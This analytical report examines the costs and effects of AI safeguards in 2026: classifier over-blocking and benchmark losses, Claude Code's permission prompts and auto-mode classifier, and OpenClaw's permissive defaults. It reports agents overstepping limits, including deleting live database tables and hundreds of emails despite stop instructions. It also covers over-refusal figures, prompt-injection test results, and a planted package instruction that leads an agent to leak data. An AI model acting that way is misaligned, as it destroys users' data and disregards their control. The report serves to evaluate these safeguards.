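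| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 models | 80.3% | 80% | −0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified, version 5 models | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 models | 88.0% | 84.3% | −3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5 models | 45% | 42% | −3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 models | 60.9% | 55.8% | −5.1 |

The safeguards made almost no difference to scores on the SWE-bench tests, where a model fixes problems in real software projects, or on OSWorld, where it operates a desktop computer. They lowered scores more on Terminal-Bench, where the model works by typing commands. In version 2.1, a safeguard interrupted Fable in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. If the safeguards didn't affect the other attempts, the switch to Opus lowered the success rate in the interrupted ones by about 18 percentage points.

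Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes scientific work such as computational biology, which may be why the safeguards affect scores there too. The 5.1-point gap between the newer models is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

These comparisons leave out the work that the safeguards affect most. In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, the version that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Fable's cyber classifiers block this kind of task, so Anthropic didn't report a separate Fable 5 score in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models says that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because the classifiers intervened on every cyber test. Security specialists therefore get none of the new model's improvement in cyber work, while the safeguards lower scores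 on ordinary software fixes by about half a point.

### How often harmless requests are caught

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This figure includes dangerous requests Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't an over-refusal rate. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests but gave no separate figure for them.

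In the September system card's over-refusal tests, Fable 5.1 declined none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% of them on Anthropic's chat site. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers, so they measure only how often the model itself refuses.

An average across all sessions also hides large differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. A biologist might therefore run into safeguards every day that an accountant might never see.

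Many harmless requests are blocked because of a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a weakness in the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

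By September, Anthropic had reversed some of this. Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer defensive security tasks than Fable 5 did, though still more than Claude Opus 5, released in July. Part of the change comes from classifiers that make fewer mistakes, not from looser rules. But Anthropic also loosened its rules slightly by letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, on the grounds that this helps defenders more than attackers.

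Long tasks are especially likely to trigger a safeguard at some point. In one test, teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuilt programs together, and a fallback model took over when a safeguard blocked a turn. The fallback model took under 1% of the turns, but 72% of the attempts included at least one of them. If every block had ended the attempt, most attempts would have failed.

### What "with fallback" means in a ranking

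Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, scored Fable 5 at 60 in June and Opus 4.8 at 56. It listed Fable "with Opus 4.8 fallback", meaning that when a safeguard blocked a test question, Opus 4.8 answered it and the answer counted towards Fable's score.

In September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, again "with fallback", a label that doesn't name the substitute model. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since June, so the 58 isn't comparable with Fable's 60. There seems to be no published score for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, and no figure for the share of questions that another model answered, so the safeguards' effect on its score is unknown.

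Suppose 5% of Fable 5's questions went to Opus 4.8, which scored its usual 56 on them. Fable would then have scored about 60.2 without the safeguards. If 20% went to Opus, Fable would have scored 61. In either case, the safeguards would have lowered Fable's score by at most a point.

If every blocked question counted as wrong, Fable's score would fall to about 57 in the first case and 49 in the second, compared with 56 for the older model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable could have scored at most 79.1% if every interrupted attempt had counted as a failure, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

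A vendor's new model can therefore rank below its previous one if it blocks requests without offering a substitute. Falling back to a substitute model prevents this and gives users something more useful than a refusal, but it has a small drawback for safety. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks on, the system behaved slightly worse on several measures because the substitute models are less well aligned, although they are also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

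### Vetted access for specialists

The safeguards hinder specialists the most, and many of them have good reasons for their requests. Vendors can keep some of these customers through vetted access, which means checking who a customer is and what they do before loosening the safeguards for them, while everyone else keeps the safe default.

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. By September, approved life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer looser cyber safeguards through a similar programme. It also sells Claude Security to all its Enterprise customers, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. A company can therefore benefit from the stronger model's security skills without direct access to it.

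OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Two days earlier, Axios had reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published scores for Astra with and without these safeguards on the same tests, so the Claude models provide better evidence of how much such safeguards lower scores.

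Vetting can help a vendor keep customers without loosening safeguards for everyone. Suppose 50 of a vendor's 1,000 customers would leave because of the blocks, and the vendor can approve 40 of them for looser safeguards. It then loses 10 customers instead of 50 and leaves the safeguards unchanged for the other 950. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the 40 pay and how much it costs to check them.

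Vetting also helps with harm to third parties, because the vendor rather than the user decides whether to loosen a safeguard. The vendor can turn down a customer who is willing to put other people at risk. But it earns money from each customer it approves, so its incentives aren't perfect.

Some legitimate users will still have trouble getting access. An independent researcher may find it harder than a large company to prove a good purpose, and approval can take a long time to become available. Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with a small number of researchers. In September, three months after Fable's launch, it was still advising security specialists whose work Fable blocked to use Opus 5 with verified access, because Mythos 5.1 wasn't yet in the cyber programme. These customers could have turned to a less strict competitor in the meantime.

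### Whether the blocks drove customers away

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as Anthropic's answer to some, but not all, of users' complaints about Fable. With Opus 5, for example, questions about biology and chemistry no longer go to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those areas.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that he triggered Fable's classifiers only by asking about its own system card, which he found annoying. He argues that comparing Fable with Mythos is misleading for customers, because most of them could never have had Mythos. Without Fable, he says, customers who dislike being sent to Opus 5% of the time would have been using it all the time.

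This argument is good for the typical user of Anthropic's apps. It is much weaker for biologists, because Fable sent most of their work to Opus, and for developers whose software receives a refusal instead of a substitute answer. It also leaves out other companies' models, which may answer the same questions.

Complaints don't tell us how many people left, and there seem to be no published figures on cancellations caused by the blocks. Fable's sales would be hard to interpret in any case, for several reasons:

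- Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June because of US export controls, and Fable didn't return until 1 July. Customers who left during those weeks may simply have needed a working model.
- Anthropic expected very high demand and planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough computing capacity. If more people want a model than the vendor can serve, others will take the place of any biologists who leave, and sales won't fall.
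- Anthropic began keeping business customers' Fable traffic for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. Some companies may object to this more than to the blocks.

The release of Opus 5 makes the effect of the safeguards even harder to isolate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Opus 5 cost an average of $2.03 per task on its index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback. Opus 5 also scored more than 100 points higher on a test of professional work, on a scale where the leading models score around 1,800. A customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 got a lower price, better results at some tasks and fewer blocks, so the switch alone wouldn't show which of these mattered to them.

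Anthropic could learn more from its own records. Each time it narrows the biology safeguards, it could compare the change in biologists' use of Fable with the change among customers who rarely trigger the classifiers. Price changes, outages and new competitors would affect both groups, so a larger increase among biologists would suggest that the safeguards had been limiting how much they used Fable.

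The test scores at least show that gains in capability can exceed the performance lost to safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards. The previous model, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and scored 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, although it ran in a different coding tool. With that lead over OpenAI, Anthropic could give up 5 points and still be far ahead.

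The margin was much smaller in June. GPT-5.5, then the strongest OpenAI model in Anthropic's comparison, scored 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic ran it with the same tool. Mythos 5 led it by 5 points, but Fable 5 led it by little more than 1. A vendor with a 3-point lead would have fallen behind its rival with the same safeguards.

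## Approval prompts in coding agents and what replaced them

Approval prompts in Claude Code slowed users down but did not lower its test scores, and by the summer of 2026 most users had found ways to see fewer of them. In August, auto mode replaced the ask-first default. Anthropic says its tests found auto mode faster than manual review and at least as safe. Whether the change made a particular user safer depends on how carefully that person had been reading the prompts.

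### How users got around the prompts

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful, because newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands and the two figures may cover different users.

Many users had also arranged not to see some of the prompts. Anthropic published these figures, which date from about June:

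| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, at least once | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

A shell command is a typed instruction that the computer carries out. Letting an agent run one particular test command without asking is fairly safe, but 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or upload them. Together the two groups come close to the 49.5% of users who had a rule, so the percentages probably refer to all active command-line users. If so, almost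 everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection. The share of users with a rule was growing by about a percentage point a week.

At most 38% of users had fully kept the ask-first default, because the other 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" at least once. The true share was probably lower, since some of the 38% may have changed the default by writing permission rules. But someone who clicked "don't ask again" for one harmless command still mostly kept the safe default, so we can't tell from these figures how many users abandoned it.

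*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Their agents could reach the company's live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables there. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing. But no safeguard would have distinguished them from a table of customer records. Salomon and his colleagues work for a security company, and one anonymised case can't show how common this is.

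### Why people rejected plans but not commands

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it changes any files. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do read what an agent proposes when it asks rarely and describes the whole job in ordinary language. Requests to run individual commands may appear dozens of times a day, and most are probably harmless.

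The two rates don't measure attention equally well, though. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it, and the button for doing so is labeled "No, keep planning". A user may just prefer another approach. Most commands are probably harmless, so even an attentive user will reject few of them. To measure attention, researchers need to show users a command they ought to reject.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

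Anthropic tested permission prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

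| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The classifier caught almost everything the testers caught. If Claude Code had required approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier did alone.

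Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may occur because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. Users might therefore still approve most dangerous commands if a vendor only reduced the number of prompts.

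The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers. They weren't working on their own projects or risking their own files, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A programmer whose computer holds the passwords to a live database has more to lose, but has also clicked through many more prompts, so the study could be wrong in either direction. I would be surprised if real users did as badly as 13.6%, but the fall in attention during a single session is hard to dismiss.

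The choice of commands could also favour the classifier. Anthropic decided what counted as dangerous in both the study and the classifier's rules, so the planted commands may resemble those the classifier was built to stop. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the catches could have come from a few careful people who would catch nearly every dangerous command or from many people who would each catch one occasionally. In the first case, the careful people might be worse off under auto mode.

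### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each action that the agent wants to take goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt. It sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost anything, such as a rule for all Python programs.
2. With a few exceptions, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder.
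3. It sends most other actions, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives what the user has typed and the action the agent is about to take. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. A separate check scans those pages and files and warns the agent about suspected attacks.

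At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from posting a report to a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. It stopped another from cancelling training jobs on hundreds of processors. These cases don't show how much auto mode's classifier misses.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. It also let more dangerous actions through, which Anthropic accepted in return for fewer false alarms. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

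In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat an instruction to "clean up" a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. Later tests gave lower figures, but used different commands:

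| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far, March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands, August | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The drop from 17% to 11% therefore doesn't show that the classifier improved. Apollo, a British AI safety company, provided better evidence by testing the classifier after Anthropic had strengthened it, using attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

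### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March 2026. Team plans got it first, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic added the individual Pro plan in May. Business customers could try auto mode before many individual subscribers, but individuals and small teams were the first to get it as a default.

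| Kind of interactive session | Starting mode from 14 August | Starting mode from 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise plans and API keys | Ask first | Auto |
| Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Ask first | Auto |

The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed ask-first as the default for the business customers in the table. Anthropic changed that default for the outside cloud providers on 25 September and for everyone else on 28 September, so enterprises kept the older default just over six weeks longer than individuals.

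Anthropic said it wanted to give administrators time to review the change. An employer has to answer to customers and auditors if an agent leaks customer data, so it has more reason than a hobbyist to want a cautious default. Ou (2026), in *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents*, makes a similar observation from experience with both kinds of product. Business customers liked software that restricted everything at first, but consumers didn't understand the settings, and fewer of them got started. Ou gives no figures, and programmers who install coding agents are not typical consumers.

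Employers can override Anthropic's default or remove auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in the ask-first mode.

Anthropic has reversed at least one permissive change to Claude Code. On 29 September, it made auto mode the default for some scripted runs, which have nobody at the keyboard. A later version returned them to the ask-first mode, where Claude Code denies anything that would need approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

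The rules inside auto mode have changed too. In March, they blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. They now usually allow this in the project the user is working on. But the list of blocked actions has grown, from more than 20 rules to more than 40 kinds of action. In November, Anthropic began letting agents turn on, without asking the user, certain extensions that the agents had written. A user in auto mode probably wouldn't notice a rule change the way someone who relies on prompts would notice a missing prompt.

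On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Anthropic's published safety figures cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about apps that do other work, such as sending email, and whose users may not be programmers.

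Those apps already had some automatic approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself even when set to "Needs approval", and once created an email draft without asking. Users couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool entirely. Under the new default, users are at least told that a classifier is making the decisions.

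### What real sessions and pull requests can show

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged all of them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

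These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and monitoring flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then have contained serious harm, so auto mode would have been slightly worse despite its lower percentage. We can't compare the overall risk without the real counts.

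Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so users could choose it for safer work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous, which will make auto mode look safer than it is. On the other hand, an agent in auto mode may do more in each session, which gives it more chances to cause harm and would make auto mode look less safe than it is.

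Among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not be the cause, since enthusiastic programmers may be more likely both to try a new mode and to submit a lot of code. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software, since a programmer may split the same work into several requests.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, though removing prompts largely does this by definition. A more informative example is Nuro, a self-driving technology company, where an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An agent that stops to ask for permission can't do this while its user is asleep. Anthropic chose these customers for its own publicity, so it is unlikely to have included dissatisfied ones.

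At Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms alone could therefore explain Gusto's figure, although the engineers Vorwerck interviewed thought the blocks made sense.

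The staggered launch offers a better way to measure how auto mode affects output and accidents. Between 14 August and 25 September, auto mode was the default for Team plans but not for Enterprise plans. Anthropic could compare the changes in each group, counting only users who had never chosen a mode themselves. Small teams and large companies differ, but the comparison would not depend on who had volunteered for auto mode.

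### Whether safety and convenience both rose

The answer depends on what a user did before the change.

| Previous habit | Likely effect on safety | Likely effect on convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Read every prompt carefully | Lower | Higher |
| Approved almost everything | Higher | Higher |
| Had a rule that allowed almost anything | Higher, because auto mode sets the rule aside | Slightly lower if the classifier blocks harmless work |
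| Always started in bypass mode | None unless the user switches | None unless the user switches |

The March report acknowledged that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression", and that auto mode was no substitute for careful review of critical systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The 52 cases behind the 17% miss rate included some that an employee had denied, which shows that attentive people do sometimes stop an agent in time.

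The case for auto mode is much stronger for people who approve almost everything. Even if programmers working on their own projects were four times as attentive as the paid testers, they would catch about 54% of dangerous commands. The classifier caught 83% in its worst published test. Anthropic's involvement is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but only a very large bias would reverse the result.

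Auto mode could still cause more accidents in total if it leads agents to attempt many more dangerous actions. In the tester study, people let through 86.4% of the planted commands and the classifier let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under manual approval. Someone who would have caught 89% by hand already matches the classifier, so for them any increase in attempts would mean more got through. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which saves time but gives it more chances to guess wrong.

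The new default didn't automatically apply to the least protected users. Users who had already set a starting mode kept it, although Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. Launching the program with an instruction to skip permissions still turns on bypass mode.

### Willison's reservations about attacks

Agents can cause accidents, and hostile text can also hijack them, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks, ten times each, on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

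| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, so this test provides very little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI's automatic review had a clearer effect, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of that feature shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

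Willison was enthusiastic about bypass mode but warned people not to use it. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

Willison gave the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and the classifier doesn't have access to the instructions that led to it. The classifier might block the download because the source is unfamiliar, but then it would also have to block many harmless packages.

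Willison would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that a successful attacker finds nothing valuable. This doesn't depend on a person or a classifier recognising the danger, but someone has to set it up, as with any sandbox.

### What rival coding agents do by default

Other coding agents range from asking the user for approval to having almost no checks. The table combines product documentation with descriptions published at different times in 2026, so some entries may be out of date.

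| Product | What happens if the user changes nothing | Alternative or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A classifier reviews most risky actions | The user can choose ask-first or bypass mode |
| OpenAI's Codex (May to June) | The user approves actions | Automatic review is available but off |
| OpenCode | The agent acts without asking | It asks before reading .env files |
| Pi | The agent acts without routine prompts | Its author doubts that repeated prompts provide enough security |
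| Aider (April) | The agent runs without a sandbox | None built in |

Michael and Roesner found that Codex users who turned on automatic review had to accept it for every tool in the session. They criticise commercial agents for offering either constant prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes Codex as running in a sandbox without network access, and contrasts it with Aider, which has no sandbox. An agent with less access can therefore be safer than one with more, even if it prompts users less often.

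The same paper found that 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined in April asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. It lists Cursor, another coding product, among those built around approvals, access limits and user-written rules. Asking for approval was still the industry's usual approach at that point, which doesn't fit the idea that competition had already driven out safe defaults.

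Since then, Anthropic has moved to automatic checks by default, and OpenAI has offered them as an option. These checks replace some of the user's attention with computing time, which costs less. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the model usage of the classifier that runs its checks, so turning it off no longer saves them anything. Engineers wanted this kind of check before Anthropic sold it. One at Nuro had begun building a tool to approve routine actions automatically, about 90% of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person.

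OpenCode, Pi and Aider show that vendors can offer coding agents with few or no checks. OpenCode became looser in its second version, but there is no evidence here that Pi or Aider was ever stricter, so those two don't show a trend. To tell which way users are moving, we would need to know what share of each product's sessions run without any checks. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started that way before auto mode became the default. If that share has since fallen sharply, auto mode has brought people back under some protection. Otherwise, it has mainly changed things for people who were still getting prompts.

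## OpenClaw and Grok's image generator, launched with permissive settings

Two AI products that became popular in the winter of 2025–26 came with few limits. OpenClaw, a personal agent, could run commands on its owner's computer, and early versions might follow instructions from strangers. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people to show them nearly naked. OpenClaw mainly put its own users at risk, while Grok's images mostly harmed other people, because those pictured usually hadn't requested the images.

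### What OpenClaw allowed

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it twice in January 2026. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the agent can run shell commands, read and write files, manage email and calendars, and use messaging apps. Owners can also install "skills", which are instructions and programs written by other people that let the agent do new tasks.

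At first, an agent could obey anyone who messaged it if its owner hadn't listed the permitted senders. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) warned that this was especially dangerous on Telegram, where strangers could find the bot. That version, from early January, changed the default so that an unknown sender gets a code and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves it. Owners can still restore the old behaviour in the settings.

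More restrictions followed. The version numbers in the table roughly match release dates, and most of the entries come from OpenClaw's *Changelog*.

| Version | What changed by default |
|---|---|
| 2026.1.8 | Strangers need the owner's approval before the agent reads their messages |
| 2026.1.10 | Setup creates an access token (a long password), even for use on one computer |
| 2026.1.29 | The option to run without authentication disappears |
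| 2026.2.13 | Several high-risk tools no longer respond to web requests |
| 2026.3.31, beta | Installing a plugin fails if a scan finds dangerous code, unless the user overrides it |

The last of these comes from the beta's release notes (OpenClaw (2026)), which also apply the rule to some software that skills need.

### Whether it accepted outside connections by default

Security writers disagreed about which computers could connect to a new installation of OpenClaw. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, published by the security company Bitdefender, says that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default. Underhill says it accepted them only from the computer it ran on, and that many operators allowed outside connections for convenience. The copies exposed online therefore show people keeping a permissive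 default if Constantinescu is right, but abandoning a safe one if Underhill is.

OpenClaw's documentation supports Underhill for ordinary installations. *Network exposure* lists local-only access as the default on a regular computer, and the project's *docs* listed the same default when the project added a warning against public exposure.

Containers are an exception. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and people often use one to install software on a rented server. If OpenClaw detects that it is in a container and the user hasn't chosen a setting, it accepts connections from every network the container can reach. OpenClaw's *Security* describes this as deliberate. But another page of the documentation says the default in a container is local-only, which makes the agent unreachable from outside, and tells users to widen it. The two pages probably describe different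 versions. Constantinescu's claim may have been about containers, but it is wrong as a general description of OpenClaw.

Some users never encountered OpenClaw's own default. *openclaw gateway*, a guide from the hosting company E2B, tells customers to accept connections from every network because E2B's service requires it. The guide also has them set a token, which serves as a password for the agent.

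The safe network setting also depended on a much looser rule about which connections to trust. In January, OpenClaw gave full access, without a password, to any connection that seemed to come from the computer it ran on. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* explains that this failed when owners misconfigured a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Every outside request then looked local, and OpenClaw let it in. Users made the original mistake by opening a closed system, but the permissive default made that mistake serious.

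### Why the exposure counts differ

| Count | Date | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 | Late January 2026 | Copies with no authentication |
| Over 1,800 | Late January | Control panels visible from the internet |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Web pages with titles from the project's earlier names |
| Over 135,000 | 12 February | Copies facing the internet |
| 250,586 | Not given | Entries on a public list of exposed copies |

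OpenClaw was spreading quickly, so later counts should be higher, but growth can't explain all of the difference. Constantinescu notes that the figure of 135,000 from the company SecurityScorecard was far above other counts reported earlier the same day, so most of that jump must come from how the researchers searched.

The count of 21,639 is from Censys, which also helped scan for Ollama. It probably missed copies behind proxies and other protective services. The largest figure, more than 250,000, is the least reliable. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* says that each entry on the list shows whether the copy is active, which suggests that the total includes some that have gone offline. It also says that China has the largest share, with about 14,000 copies, but that would be less than 6% of the total, so the two numbers probably come from different counts.

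An attacker couldn't necessarily take control of an exposed copy. Underhill says most of the copies Censys found still asked for a token. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the 1,800 control panels, counted only eight that were completely open and 47 with working authentication, according to HackingPassion's *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials*. The rest were somewhere in between. His count of eight is hard to reconcile with another researcher's count of nearly 1,000 copies with no authentication, unless the two defined "no authentication" differently.

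As with Ollama, the counts leave out copies that stayed closed, so we don't know what share of users kept the local-only default.

### What went wrong, and for whom

O'Reilly, a researcher, got into exposed systems and found passwords for AI services, access to Telegram and Slack accounts, and months of private chats. He could also send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator rights. An attacker could have done the same. The owner would have suffered most, but the chats also contained other people's messages, and forged messages could have been used to cheat the people who received them. Constantinescu adds that many exposed copies seemed to be on company networks, where an employee's choice could put customers' data at risk.

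Criminals also attacked OpenClaw users without needing an exposed copy. Between 27 January and 1 February, they published more than 230 malicious skills, many posing as trading bots or financial assistants. Kaspersky says users downloaded them thousands of times. The skills got users to install a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A closed network setting doesn't prevent this, because users install the skills themselves.

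Other losses involved no attacker. AI Insight Log reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected OpenClaw to a mailbox, and it deleted hundreds of emails despite three instructions to stop.

These reports establish that people could lose a great deal, but none of them estimates how many did.

### Whether adoption fell after authentication became mandatory

OpenClaw made authentication the default in early January and mandatory on 29 January. It has since relaxed this slightly. The current documentation again mentions a mode without authentication, but the program won't start in that mode if other machines can connect to it.

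Mandatory authentication alone would have offered little protection, because a malicious website could steal the owner's token and take over the agent after a single click. The January version that introduced the requirement also fixed this flaw, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark or endorse a project, are the best available measure of OpenClaw's popularity. The project gained more than 20,000 stars in one day in late January and had about 100,000 by the end of the month. By May, it had 366,200, according to Pirch and colleagues. Nearly three quarters of its stars therefore came after authentication became mandatory. Even the late January growth came after OpenClaw had stopped accepting strangers' messages by default and begun creating a token during setup.

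This is good evidence that OpenClaw didn't need open access to succeed, but poor evidence about whether stricter settings drove anyone away. People rarely remove a star when they stop using a program, so the star count would keep rising even if half the users left. The project was still expanding in July, when OpenClaw (2026) announced major updates to its phone and Mac apps, but the announcement doesn't include user numbers for those apps.

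### What tests of the default settings found

OpenClaw's documentation now says the product "ships with conservative defaults". Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, using the recommended default settings wherever possible, and none of the four stopped every attack.

| Agent | Description | Successful attacks, out of 16 | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Full-featured original | 16 | 366,200 |
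| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 19,900 |
| Nanobot | Deliberately small program | 7 | 41,300 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as a priority | 7 | 12,100 |

The attacks included reading another user's data, changing the agent's settings and sending messages to outsiders. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts. Some attacks didn't apply to agents with fewer features, which partly explains IronClaw's better result. Nanobot's result depends on a sandbox that is off by default, which the researchers turned on because the project recommends it on Linux.

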